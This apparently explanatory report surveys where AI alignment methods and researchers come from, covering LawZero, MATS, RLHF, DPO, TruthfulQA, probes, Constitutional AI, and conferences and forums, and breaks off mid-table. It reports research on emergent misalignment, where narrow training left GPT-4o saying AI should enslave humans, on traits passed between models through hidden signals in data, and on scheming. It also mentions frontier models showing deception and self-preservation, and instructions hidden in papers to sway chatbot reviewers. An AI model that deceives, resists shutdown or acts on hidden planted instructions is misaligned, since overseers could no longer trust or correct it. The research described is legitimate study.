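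### Mixed forms

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, a large AI institute in the same city. In 2025 he also launched LawZero, a non-profit where he directs the research. He says in *Introducing LawZero* that he set it up to put safety ahead of commercial aims, after frontier models had begun to show behaviours such as deception and self-preservation.

LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. More recently, he has argued that developers could turn such a predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, critics doubt that the guarantees would hold as well in practice. They also say the system may come too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

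LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn. In September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will fund a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). By comparison, Britain's two new university laboratories began with about £8 million each. Like the charity that hires staff for Russell's centre, LawZero can recruit without going through a university department, and Bengio can still work with the university's students and professors.

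Governments that help pay for an AI system may have their own plans for it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and that LawZero's board would help decide whom to work with and how to share its research.

Other professors combine a university post with work for a company. Roger Grosse has worked on Anthropic's alignment team while a professor at Toronto. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Company roles can give an academic access to models or influence over a company's decisions, but they also make the academic a less independent critic, and students may lose a supervisor. Sam Bowman started an alignment group at New York University in 2022 but later moved to Anthropic, and the group had closed by 2024.

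MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) does part of a graduate school's work without belonging to a university. It pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, who supervise a project. Applications grew about 20-fold in three years, and by late 2025 the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. It can bring someone into the field in months, while a doctorate often takes five years or more.

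MATS is shorter than a doctorate, so it leaves less time to learn what others have already done. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods. MATS also gives no degree, which matters to anyone who later wants a faculty post, and it relies on a few donors. Many people could reasonably do MATS before or during a doctorate.

### Bengio's call to leave the frontier labs

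On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's goal of releasing its next model. He rejects the argument that one company or country must win this race because the others would be worse. He also admits that for years he avoided facing the possible harm of his own research.

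Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a company, above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in the matter, since the letter presents LawZero as an alternative that needs people.

The companies' main counter-argument was that they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. Bengio had already told Fortune in January that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed this. Some employees who share Bengio's fears have also stayed at the companies. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

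Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was joining METR, the non-profit that tests advanced models, to show that independent checks were possible. He describes the dilemma of former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Unlike Bengio, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed urged those still there to keep holding the company to its mission.

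Whether leaving a company helps depends on what someone can change from inside and who would replace them. Someone who can delay an unsafe release may do more good by staying. The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose work mainly makes products easier to sell, or whose findings the company won't publish.

Universities could hire some of the people who leave, but salaries would be only part of the cost. Postdoctoral posts in Britain for 100 of them would cost £7.2 million a year, at the £72,000 each used earlier, including overhead. That is a little over a quarter of the Alignment Project's first round. If each also used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, that would add about $55 million a year at list prices, nearly six times the cost of the posts. Nvidia's pledge for British safety research is worth a similar amount each year, but many groups will share it, and it does not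 provide access to closed models.

A university could hire experienced people from companies much more easily into temporary posts than permanent ones. A centre usually can't create permanent posts, and a department would want to see publications, which people from a secretive company may not have. Krueger noted that at Cambridge someone outside the permanent faculty could lead a group and supervise students without having to teach. Outside money could fund such posts, and the people hired would bring knowledge of frontier models that few academics have. They would have to accept less pay and, in most cases, a contract with an end date.

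| | University group | Frontier lab | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Usually limited to public access or a partnership | Best access, but not for every employee | By agreement with companies; may require costly security |
| Computing | Limited by grants and donated capacity | $2,400 of AI a day for OpenAI's median researcher | Varies; large at Resolution |
| Pay | Doctoral stipend about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary | Highest, often with shares | Varies; Resolution pays above academic norms but offers no match for company shares |
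| Choice of topic and publication | Wide for professors, within grant terms and their field's standards | Subject to company priorities and review | Free of shareholders, but dependent on donors |
| Length of support | Permanent for tenured professors, often two or three years for postdoctoral researchers | Open-ended, but a company can close a team quickly | Usually as long as the grants last |

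## Which alignment methods began in universities?

Universities can produce good ideas even with little computing power. Six well-known cases suggest that they have supplied many of the ideas behind today's alignment methods, mostly through ordinary research groups and seldom through alignment centres. Companies have done most of the work of applying those ideas to large models. Most of the papers behind these methods list their authors' employers and funders, so readers can check where the ideas came from.

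### Learning from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback predates the companies that made it famous. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published TAMER, a method in which a person watches a machine and scores its actions. The machine learns to predict the scores and picks actions with high predicted scores. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first systems to resemble today's.

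People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, working in France, built a method that learns from such comparisons. A year later, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University published a system that asks for preferences between pairs of short clips. Both groups worked on fairly small problems, and Wilson's group tested its system only with simulated answers.

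*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error. One network plays a video game or controls a simulated robot. A person compares two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network learns to assign rewards that predict those choices, and the first trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The person then compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

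If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the estimated chance that the person prefers clip A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

A lead of one point gives a chance of 73 per cent. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

The method nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robot tasks after 700 comparisons, although it never saw the true score. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which are hard to reward with a hand-written formula, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

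In their paper, Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group and gather feedback much as Wilson's did. They present the step up to deep learning as their main contribution. That step required changes to the method as well as more computing power. The earlier systems relied on features that researchers had chosen by hand, which was impractical for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues also had to keep collecting feedback during training. When they collected it all at the start, a network playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

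OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 experiments were cheap. A single Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in human labour. The full set needed many runs, but a good university group could probably have paid for them. The labs' advantage was more likely their staff, who knew how to make deep reinforcement learning work. Money mattered more later, when OpenAI applied the method to language models, first for summarising text and then for following instructions.

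Two of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI, three worked at DeepMind, and the sixth listed no employer. The paper thanks both companies for their support and names no outside grant. The alignment centres still had some influence. Jan Leike had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the introduction cites Bostrom and Russell on machines whose objectives differ from ours. It also describes the method as the special case of Berkeley's assistance games where the human can only state preferences. The centres helped to explain why the problem mattered, but most of the technique came from elsewhere.

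Developers still rely on the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook published in August, gives it a full chapter.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a language model on human feedback usually takes three stages. Developers first train it on good example answers. They then train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The last stage is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to replace the second and third stages with a single, much simpler one.

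Their starting point is the goal that developers were already pursuing. They want a model π that earns a high reward r(x, y) for its answer y to a prompt x, but they subtract a penalty, with weight β, when it strays too far from the original model, π_ref. Researchers already knew what the best possible model looks like:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. It is very expensive to estimate, so the formula had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

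r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In Bradley and Terry's formula, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels. That leaves a loss function that developers can calculate directly:

L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

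The person preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, E is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The method needs no separate reward model because the language model's probabilities, relative to the original model's, provide the reward. It needs no reinforcement learning because a model that fits the comparisons between answers is already the best model for the reward it implies. Developers can therefore train the model on a fixed set of comparisons, much as they would train a program to sort photographs, without having it generate new answers.

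Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside σ is 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or about 0.69. The predicted chance that a person would choose the preferred answer therefore rises from one in two to two in three, and the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41. If training had instead halved the preferred answer's probability and doubled the rejected answer's, the next update would give this pair twice as much weight. A simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

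GPT-4 judged the new method's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for summaries produced with standard reinforcement learning. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred the new one 58 per cent of the time. The largest model tested had only 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the team left open whether the method would work on much larger models. Meta soon showed that it did, using the method in 2024 for Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

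All six authors were at Stanford. Their funding came from a university seed grant for AI in education, the US Navy's research office and a graduate fellowship. A Stanford centre for large AI models provided some of the computing. None of this was a grant to an alignment centre, but the team depended on two companies for data. OpenAI had collected the comparisons of summaries used in one test, and Anthropic had collected the 170,000 dialogues used in another. The idea would have been much harder to test if the companies had kept their data private.

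The method is now taught as standard. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training simpler and more stable, and the 2026 textbook covers it and three later variants.

### TruthfulQA

A language model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

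To build the test, the team wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, which is unusual for a language test but makes sense if larger models are better at copying popular misconceptions.

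A model can be truthful on this test by refusing to answer, so the team also scored whether answers were informative. The best model's answers were both truthful and informative 21 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the person's.

Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans were at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI. Evans writes in *Owain Evans* that his Oxford work was at the Future of Humanity Institute. The test is the only one of the six cases that clearly began at an alignment centre, but the team still needed a company's model, and they thank OpenAI in the acknowledgements for academic access to its systems. Companies took up the test quickly, and the paper's appendix includes results for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

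Researchers still used TruthfulQA in 2026, though often for a different purpose. They ran it before and after an experiment to check whether unrelated training had made a model less truthful.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to find out what information a neural network contains. A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict something, such as whether a picture shows a lion, from one layer's numbers. It calculates Wh + b, where h is the list of numbers, and converts the result into probabilities. Researchers train only W and b, so the probe does not change the network.

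The pair compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99 per cent of the time. Probes on later layers almost always did better, and the last was wrong 31 per cent of the time. The pair also used probes to find a fault in a very deep network that had a shortcut past its first half. The network seemed to be training properly, but the probes showed the first half was contributing nothing.

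Both men were at the University of Montreal, and their funding came mainly from Canadian research agencies and public computing services. The paper is about image recognition and does not discuss alignment, but the same technique can also be used to look for signs that a language model is misleading someone. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to detect software flaws, mentions earlier work that used them to study hallucinations and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

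University researchers can use probes on an open model without much help from a company, because a probe is small and takes little compute to train. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information the probe was trained to detect, but the network may not be using that information.

### Constitutional AI

Human feedback typically requires people to make tens of thousands of comparisons, and it is hard to tell what values their choices reflect as a whole. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the comparisons about harm with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

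Training has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles and then rewrites it. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model might explain how, then criticise that answer for invading the neighbour's privacy and rewrite it as a refusal. Developers repeat this for many requests and train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produces pairs of answers and another model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The rest works like reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that an AI makes the comparisons about harm.

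In tests on a model with 52 billion parameters, human raters found the new assistant less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human feedback. It was also less likely to avoid difficult subjects. With too much training, it became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team still used human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

The work came from Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues. The paper has 51 authors, many of whom built or ran the computing systems, while the main papers in the other five cases have at most nine. Few universities could have assembled such a team. But Bai and colleagues say their first stage was very similar to earlier methods for improving a model through criticism, and researchers at New York University had worked on one of those methods. Anthropic's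 main contribution was to combine existing methods into a complete training process and show that it worked on a large model.

Anthropic still uses the idea, and published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

### Emergent misalignment

The most recent case is a finding about how training can go wrong. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

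Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security lesson. The team therefore suspects that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. They first reported the effect in February 2025, and other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

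*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the result on GPT-4o and found that the model's TruthfulQA score also fell by 19.5 percentage points. Among open models, the effect depended on the model's size and how well aligned it was at the start. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards, an approach similar to a linear probe.

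The original work lists eight affiliations for its nine authors. Five are universities: Warsaw University of Technology, University College London, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. The others are the UK's AISI and two non-profits, including Truthful AI, which Evans leads. MATS's page *Owain Evans* describes Truthful AI as independent. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,171,120 to support the group, and Good Ventures later listed the amount as $1,652,076. The grant's stated purpose was to test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

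University researchers contributed to this discovery, but no university centre was responsible for it. The team could work on GPT-4o because OpenAI lets outsiders pay to train its models further. Researchers at OpenAI, who have access to the models' internals, later identified a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens. They also found that a small amount of further training on harmless examples reduced the problem.

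### From idea to large model

| Method or finding | Where the idea arose | Where it worked at scale | Mainly responsible | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Universities in the US and France | OpenAI and DeepMind | Several university groups, then two companies | Standard in training chatbots |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | Meta and other developers | One university group | Taught as a standard method, with several variants |
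| TruthfulQA | Oxford, with OpenAI | Needed no scaling, but used company models | A centre and a company researcher | Still a test in alignment experiments |
| Linear probes | Montreal | Works on large models at little cost | One university group | Established research tool |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, building on earlier work | Anthropic | A company | Anthropic still trains with a constitution |
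| Emergent misalignment | A non-profit with university and government researchers | Company models from the start | A mixed team | Active research topic |

Universities helped originate at least five of the six methods. When a method needed large models to show that it was useful, a company usually finished developing it. Probes and TruthfulQA were cheap enough for academics to develop almost entirely on their own.

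Having an idea and scaling it are less distinct than they appear in the table. Christiano and colleagues needed new ideas to make human feedback work in complex games. Someone also had to see that a technique for training systems to play games could help with alignment. People who were already worried about misaligned AI did much of that work, and some of them had come from the centres or read the centres' books.

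The teams that developed probes and direct preference optimisation relied on general research funding, and neither needed an alignment centre. A donor who wants new alignment methods might therefore do well to support good machine learning groups, including some that don't describe their work as alignment. But these groups choose topics for their own reasons and may never work on a problem that matters only for alignment. For such problems, a donor has more reason to fund a specialised centre.

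### The missing failures and the moving researchers

These six cases are all successes, so they don't show how often each kind of employer succeeds. The table omits Berkeley's assistance games, for example, because developers have not adopted them. If universities had tried 100 ideas and companies ten, and three from each had worked, the table would list equal numbers from both, even though a company's idea would have been ten times as likely to work. A fair test would follow every idea that centres, ordinary groups and companies tried from its start, including those that failed.

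The answer also depends on how far back one looks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began at two companies if it is dated to the 2017 paper, but at universities if it is dated to the earlier TAMER. Earlier starting points are generally at universities, because they did more of the early AI research.

Researchers' employers also don't reliably show where they learned their skills. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University before he co-founded Anthropic. Sam Bowman is listed under Anthropic on the constitutional AI paper, which came out the same year he started his alignment group at New York University.

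Evans and Hilton worked together again on *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). By then Evans had left Oxford for his non-profit, and Hilton had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Their co-authors included people at Anthropic and at universities. The team gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The preference passed on only when the two models had the same or a closely matched starting point. Misalignment could pass on in the same way, and the team used TruthfulQA as one of its checks.

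Classified by affiliation, TruthfulQA is a joint project of a university and a company, and the later paper is the work of a company, several non-profits and some universities. Two people worked on both. The Oxford institute gave Evans time to work on truthfulness before there was much demand for it, and some of the benefit appeared elsewhere after he had left. The institute gets no credit for that when papers are classified by affiliation, but affiliations also can't show how much credit it deserves, since Evans might have done similar work anywhere.

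## What do conferences and peer review add?

Direct preference optimisation and the 2017 work on learning from human preferences both appeared at NeurIPS, one of the large annual conferences where machine learning researchers review each other's papers. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI review and publish full papers, as journals do in most sciences, and acceptance by one of them helps a career about as much as an article in a good journal does in other fields. Their fixed deadlines suit a fast-moving field because authors get a decision within months and can try the next conference if rejected.

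Journal databases miss much of the field. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) had to download 20,549 papers from two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and extract the authors' employers from the files. About 9 per cent of the papers had authors from both universities and companies, and academics led most of these collaborations.

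AAAI's reviewers do not see authors' names, and each person may submit at most ten papers. For the January 2026 conference, AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* set a submission deadline of 1 August 2025. A first round of rejections was due on 12 September. The remaining authors had a week in October to answer their reviewers, and final decisions were due on 8 November, 99 days after the deadline.

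A good reviewer notices a missing comparison or a weak statistic before other people build on the result, and usually has no stake in the result. Review inside a company is a poor substitute if most comments are about how a paper will look, as the former OpenAI employee said they are.

### Where alignment researchers can present their work

AAAI has had a separate alignment track since its 2025 conference. Zico Kolter, who also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, was one of that year's two programme chairs. The track should make it more likely that an alignment paper reaches reviewers who know the subject, which matters at a conference that received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track for 2026. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the papers it reviewed in 2025.

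The large conferences also host workshops, which usually last a day and accept shorter or less finished papers. A workshop at ICLR in 2025 on how people and AI systems adapt to each other received more than 100 submissions. ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, was in its third year in 2026, according to AI Safety Tracker.

Two smaller conferences specialise in related subjects. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) covers attacks, privacy and reliability, and had published 130 papers by 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

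Other meetings choose their participants. FAR AI, which Adam Gleave founded after leaving Berkeley, runs a series of Alignment Workshops for people from universities, companies and governments. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 300 attendees that December, just before NeurIPS. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 in March 2026, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 that July. The London organisers asked applicants about their experience and interest in alignment, and kyungeunlim, in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, found the selection stricter than expected.

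Berkeley's centre, CHAI, holds an annual workshop in Pacific Grove. CHAI (2022) counted nearly 145 people there, and CHAI (2024) counted more than 200, a record at the time. For 2026, CHAI planned to invite about 250. Anyone could propose a poster, and presenters of accepted posters were guaranteed a place. Applicants were to hear within two weeks of the deadline, which is faster than any journal or large conference, though a poster abstract is much easier to judge than a paper.

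People at such meetings can talk frankly about unfinished work. The Seoul workshop was off the record by default, and the Berkeley one uses the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A researcher may get better criticism in conversation there than from anonymous reviewers, but outsiders cannot read that criticism or find out whether the researcher acted on it. FAR AI does put recordings of its San Diego talks online.

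### What followed from the 2022 workshop on provably safe AI?

In October 2022 Russell's centre tried to start a research programme with a workshop at Berkeley on provably safe and beneficial AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $93,856 for the workshop through its Convergence Accelerator, a scheme that pays for research with practical uses and that tested possible topics by funding workshops on them.

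Russell reports that 51 people attended over three days. They came from AI, control theory, safety engineering, philosophy, law, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification) and several other fields. Their main task was to write a research agenda. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF would use their report, together with one from a sister workshop on the ethical design of AI, to decide whether to fund a programme worth up to $40 million over three years. One question for discussion was how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI systems could not run on them.

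The programme did not happen. NSF had paid for eleven workshops and picked three topics for 2023: fair access to water, chemical sensors, and designs inspired by nature. It invited proposals on those three in May (NSF, 2023). With eleven ideas competing, any one of them was unlikely to be chosen, and the sister workshop's proposal also failed.

*C-Accel Track Recommendation*, Raschid's report from the sister workshop, describes a difficulty with the Berkeley approach. Proving that a system behaves well requires an exact definition of good behaviour. Most people want a self-driving car to drive safely, for example, but there is no clear measure of safe driving.

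NSF did fund related research through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but the Berkeley workshop probably deserves little credit. The programme grew out of concern about robots and other autonomous systems, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Alur's workshop brought together the programme's grant holders and other researchers. They could not agree on a single definition of safety, and listed better languages for specifying it among the problems still to solve, so the difficulty that Raschid's group had raised was still open more than two years after the Berkeley workshop.

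Researchers also pursued the theme without NSF. *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes a meeting in Berkeley in April 2024 that led to a position paper on giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In the paper's scheme, a verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to check a system against a specification of safety. Russell and Sanjit Seshia, who had both given overview talks in 2022, spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco in March 2025.

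This continuity is weak evidence that the 2022 workshop had an effect. Russell had been calling for provably beneficial AI for years, and the organisers of the 2024 meeting say that its participants had "independently converged" on their approach. The earlier workshop may have helped some of them to meet sooner, but it did not win the funding it was designed to win.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

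NSF had funded separate meetings for safety and ethics researchers, and Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the same division in published papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They use "safety" to mean technical work on making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, which is broader than alignment. They use "ethics" to mean work on the social and moral effects of AI, such as bias, privacy and accountability.

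The pair started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, leaving out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 because the proceedings were not ready. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but also matched many irrelevant ones. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

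| Conferences | All papers | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 48,122 | 2,825 | 6% |
| Five language-processing venues | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4% |
| FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) | 890 | 814 | 91% |
| AIES (AI, ethics and society) | 583 | 535 | 92% |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86% |

Only about one paper in 17 at the four big machine learning conferences was about safety or ethics. Because those conferences are so large, they still published almost twice as many such papers as the three specialist conferences.

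Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They classed papers scoring 1 as pure safety, papers scoring 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. They classified authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers.

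The collaboration analysis covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two people from the same camp, compared with about half if people chose their co-authors at random.

The result is less stark than it sounds, because 51 per cent of these 4,564 people were mixed authors and it is not clear how they were counted. The pair also report same-camp figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, which fit the overall 83.1 per cent only if there are two camps and no mixed group. The mixed authors were probably assigned to whichever camp was closer. Under the strict definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed.

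Part of the 83.1 per cent also results from the method. Researchers are assigned to camps partly by the keywords in their papers, so two who have written a paper together are more likely to be put in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, which does not correct for this.

Their other measures show a smaller gap. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps, which the pair take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53 per cent, so a few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever they work on. Ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, measured by the share of pairs linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps. That share was 16.9 per cent for safety–ethics pairs, 15.0 per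 cent for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors.

The study is good evidence that people who publish on one of these subjects mostly write with others who do the same. It does not show that they ignore work on the other subject, because co-authorship doesn't show what people read. It also provides little evidence about alignment in particular, because its safety keywords include general terms such as "testing" and "validation", and it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears.

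Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and review panels that include both safety and ethics researchers. They see the Paris association's conference as a promising start, though its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. A mixed panel could help with review as well as collaboration, since an ethics researcher may question assumptions that safety researchers share.

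### Publishing on forums

Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about advanced AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers can reply within hours, often in great detail. According to Transformer, traditional venues rarely offer this kind of discussion.

In 2023 David Krueger listed three reasons researchers outside universities often gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The second problem is fairly easy to fix, for instance by working with an academic co-author. The first is more worrying, because the person most likely to spot a mistake may be someone the researchers have never thought of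 talking to.

A forum community can also develop its own standards. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a culture with its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". She thought that shared beliefs had helped the community grow and spread its ideas. They can also make it harder for an outsider to object. To join the Alignment Forum, even a researcher with a job in alignment must earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Krueger warned that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss the people there as overconfident beginners.

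Researchers who bypass conferences and peer review can end up repeating old work. The language researchers who complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover old methods blame this partly on the newcomers' lack of contact with mainstream academic venues. A reviewer who knows the older papers can point them out, but only if the newcomers submit their work.

Mistakes may also survive longer among people who expect the same result. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers tended to see what they hoped to see. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group who already expect dangerous AI write most of the work on scheming, and may read too much into a model's behaviour. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stronger evidence.

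Peer review might not have prevented this, since leading journals published some of the ape studies. Opinion shifted after Herbert Terrace re-examined video of his own chimpanzee in 1979 and concluded that it had mostly been copying its teachers.

### Slow and unreliable reviews

Defenders of the forums can fairly object that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. AAAI's 99 days are consistent with his estimate. Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers at all.

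The reviews can also be bad. Reviewing a dense technical paper is hard, unpaid and often compulsory, and some academics hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to write a favourable review. Even careful reviewers often disagree. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them.

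Most machine learning researchers now post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. Preprints remove most of the delay for readers, but they also give authors less reason to go through review, especially if their reputation depends more on online attention.

Other researchers had already reproduced emergent misalignment by the time a journal published the discovery. Those replications were a harder test than peer review could have been, since reviewers rarely rerun experiments. A theoretical argument posted on a forum seldom gets such a test, so its writer has more to gain from a critical reader they have never met.

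## What can publication counts and benchmarks show?

Reviewers judge one paper at a time. People usually compare whole universities and companies by counting their papers and citations. They check whether AI systems are getting safer by using benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score. Both kinds of number are easy to quote in a grant report, but they are weaker evidence of better methods than they seem.

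### Who publishes most?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a Georgetown University project that tracks research by topic. In its tables for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon has the most articles on AI safety, with 646. Google has 363, but they averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's. The last two columns below cover articles that were among the most cited 10% for their year.

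| Organisation | Articles | Citations per article | Most-cited articles | Share of its articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90 | 126 | 20% |
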